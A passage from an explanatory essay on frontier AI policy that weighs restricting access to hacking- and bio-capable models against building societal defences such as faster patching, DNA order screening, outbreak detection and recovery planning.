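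They also disagree about how well society can adapt. Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence is the history of fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks. Fuzzers have long found flaws at a scale no human could match. Anyone could download them, and defenders gained more than attackers because they knew their own systems better. But fuzzers only find flaws, whereas the best models can also plan and carry out much of an attack. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that for a time in the internet's early years, teenagers could knock major websites offline.

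They acknowledge that resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and that the US government has done little of this so far. Ordering one company to withhold a model is far easier. A supporter of strict controls could reasonably answer that resilience measures protect no one until they are funded.

The positions overlap in practice. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access may help in the short run, and Toner finds that many supporters of non-proliferation, when pressed, want a delay of only a year or two. A delay prevents the attacks that would have happened during it, even if nobody uses the time to prepare defences. But if the danger lasts for decades afterwards, most of the benefit has to come from what defenders do during the delay.

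### What defenders can do with the time

Of the ways to use the time that access controls buy, repairing software has been tried the most. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, so they could look for flaws in their own products and in widely used software. The public got Fable 5 two months later. Z.ai applied the same principle when it delayed releasing the GLM-5.3 weights by two weeks. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare in this way.

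Early access helps a company find a flaw and write a fix, but the fix protects people only after they install it. A browser can update itself on most computers within days or weeks, but a hospital may have to wait for a manufacturer to approve a change to a scanner and then take the scanner out of service. Publishing a fix also reveals to attackers where the flaw was, as GLM-5.3 showed with Firefox.

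A few months can therefore be enough to fix flaws in products that a large company updates centrally, if the company gets the model at the start, but most hospitals, schools, power grids and small public offices need longer. For this reason, Kapoor and Narayanan call Project Glasswing important but insufficient. Toner suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the abilities of frontier models into the security products they already buy, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. Recovery plans are especially useful because they help even when nobody found the flaw before the attack. For example, an operator that can restore its systems from backups within a day is much less vulnerable to extortion.

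Access controls would buy no time if somebody discovered a technique that made models already in circulation much better at hacking, a possibility Toner mentions. Nobody could withdraw those models, so only defences already in place would help.

Defenses take longer to build in biology than in software. The quickest measure is probably to screen DNA orders, which means that the company making the DNA compares the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and checks who the customer is. Companies that already do this could improve their software within months, and Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that trusted experts try to get dangerous material past the checks to find the gaps. But a terrorist can order from a company that does not screen, so the measure works well only if the law covers every supplier. Legal protection can also be removed faster than it was built. In January 2025, President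 Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which contained the screening rules that Toner cites.

Stockpiling protective equipment takes longer, and so does building networks that detect outbreaks early, for example by testing sewage for unusual viruses. A detection network has to run for a while to establish what a normal reading looks like. Vaccines are slower still. The first COVID-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to approval, a record, and most of the world waited longer for doses. Toner therefore favours factories that can switch quickly between vaccines, and drugs that work against many viruses. Both would take years. She says she is not a biosecurity expert and offers her list only as a sketch.

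A few months would be enough time to tighten existing checks against a known pathogen, but not to prepare a population for a new one. This is another reason to make access rules stricter for biology than for most hacking.

The buffer for biology may already have begun. Toner thought in 2025 that it had, for models that help novices make known pathogens, relying partly on OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningful help. The laboratory trial that summer found no clear benefit on its main measure, so she may have been early, though an early warning gives defenders more time. In September 2026, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 could help with known biological weapons. If open models trail in biology by the same four to seven months as in other fields, one could match that help as early as January to April 2027. A DNA screening law that a parliament took up in December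 2026 would probably not be in force by then. Nobody has established that the gap is the same in biology, and AISI warns against applying its results on hacking to other fields.
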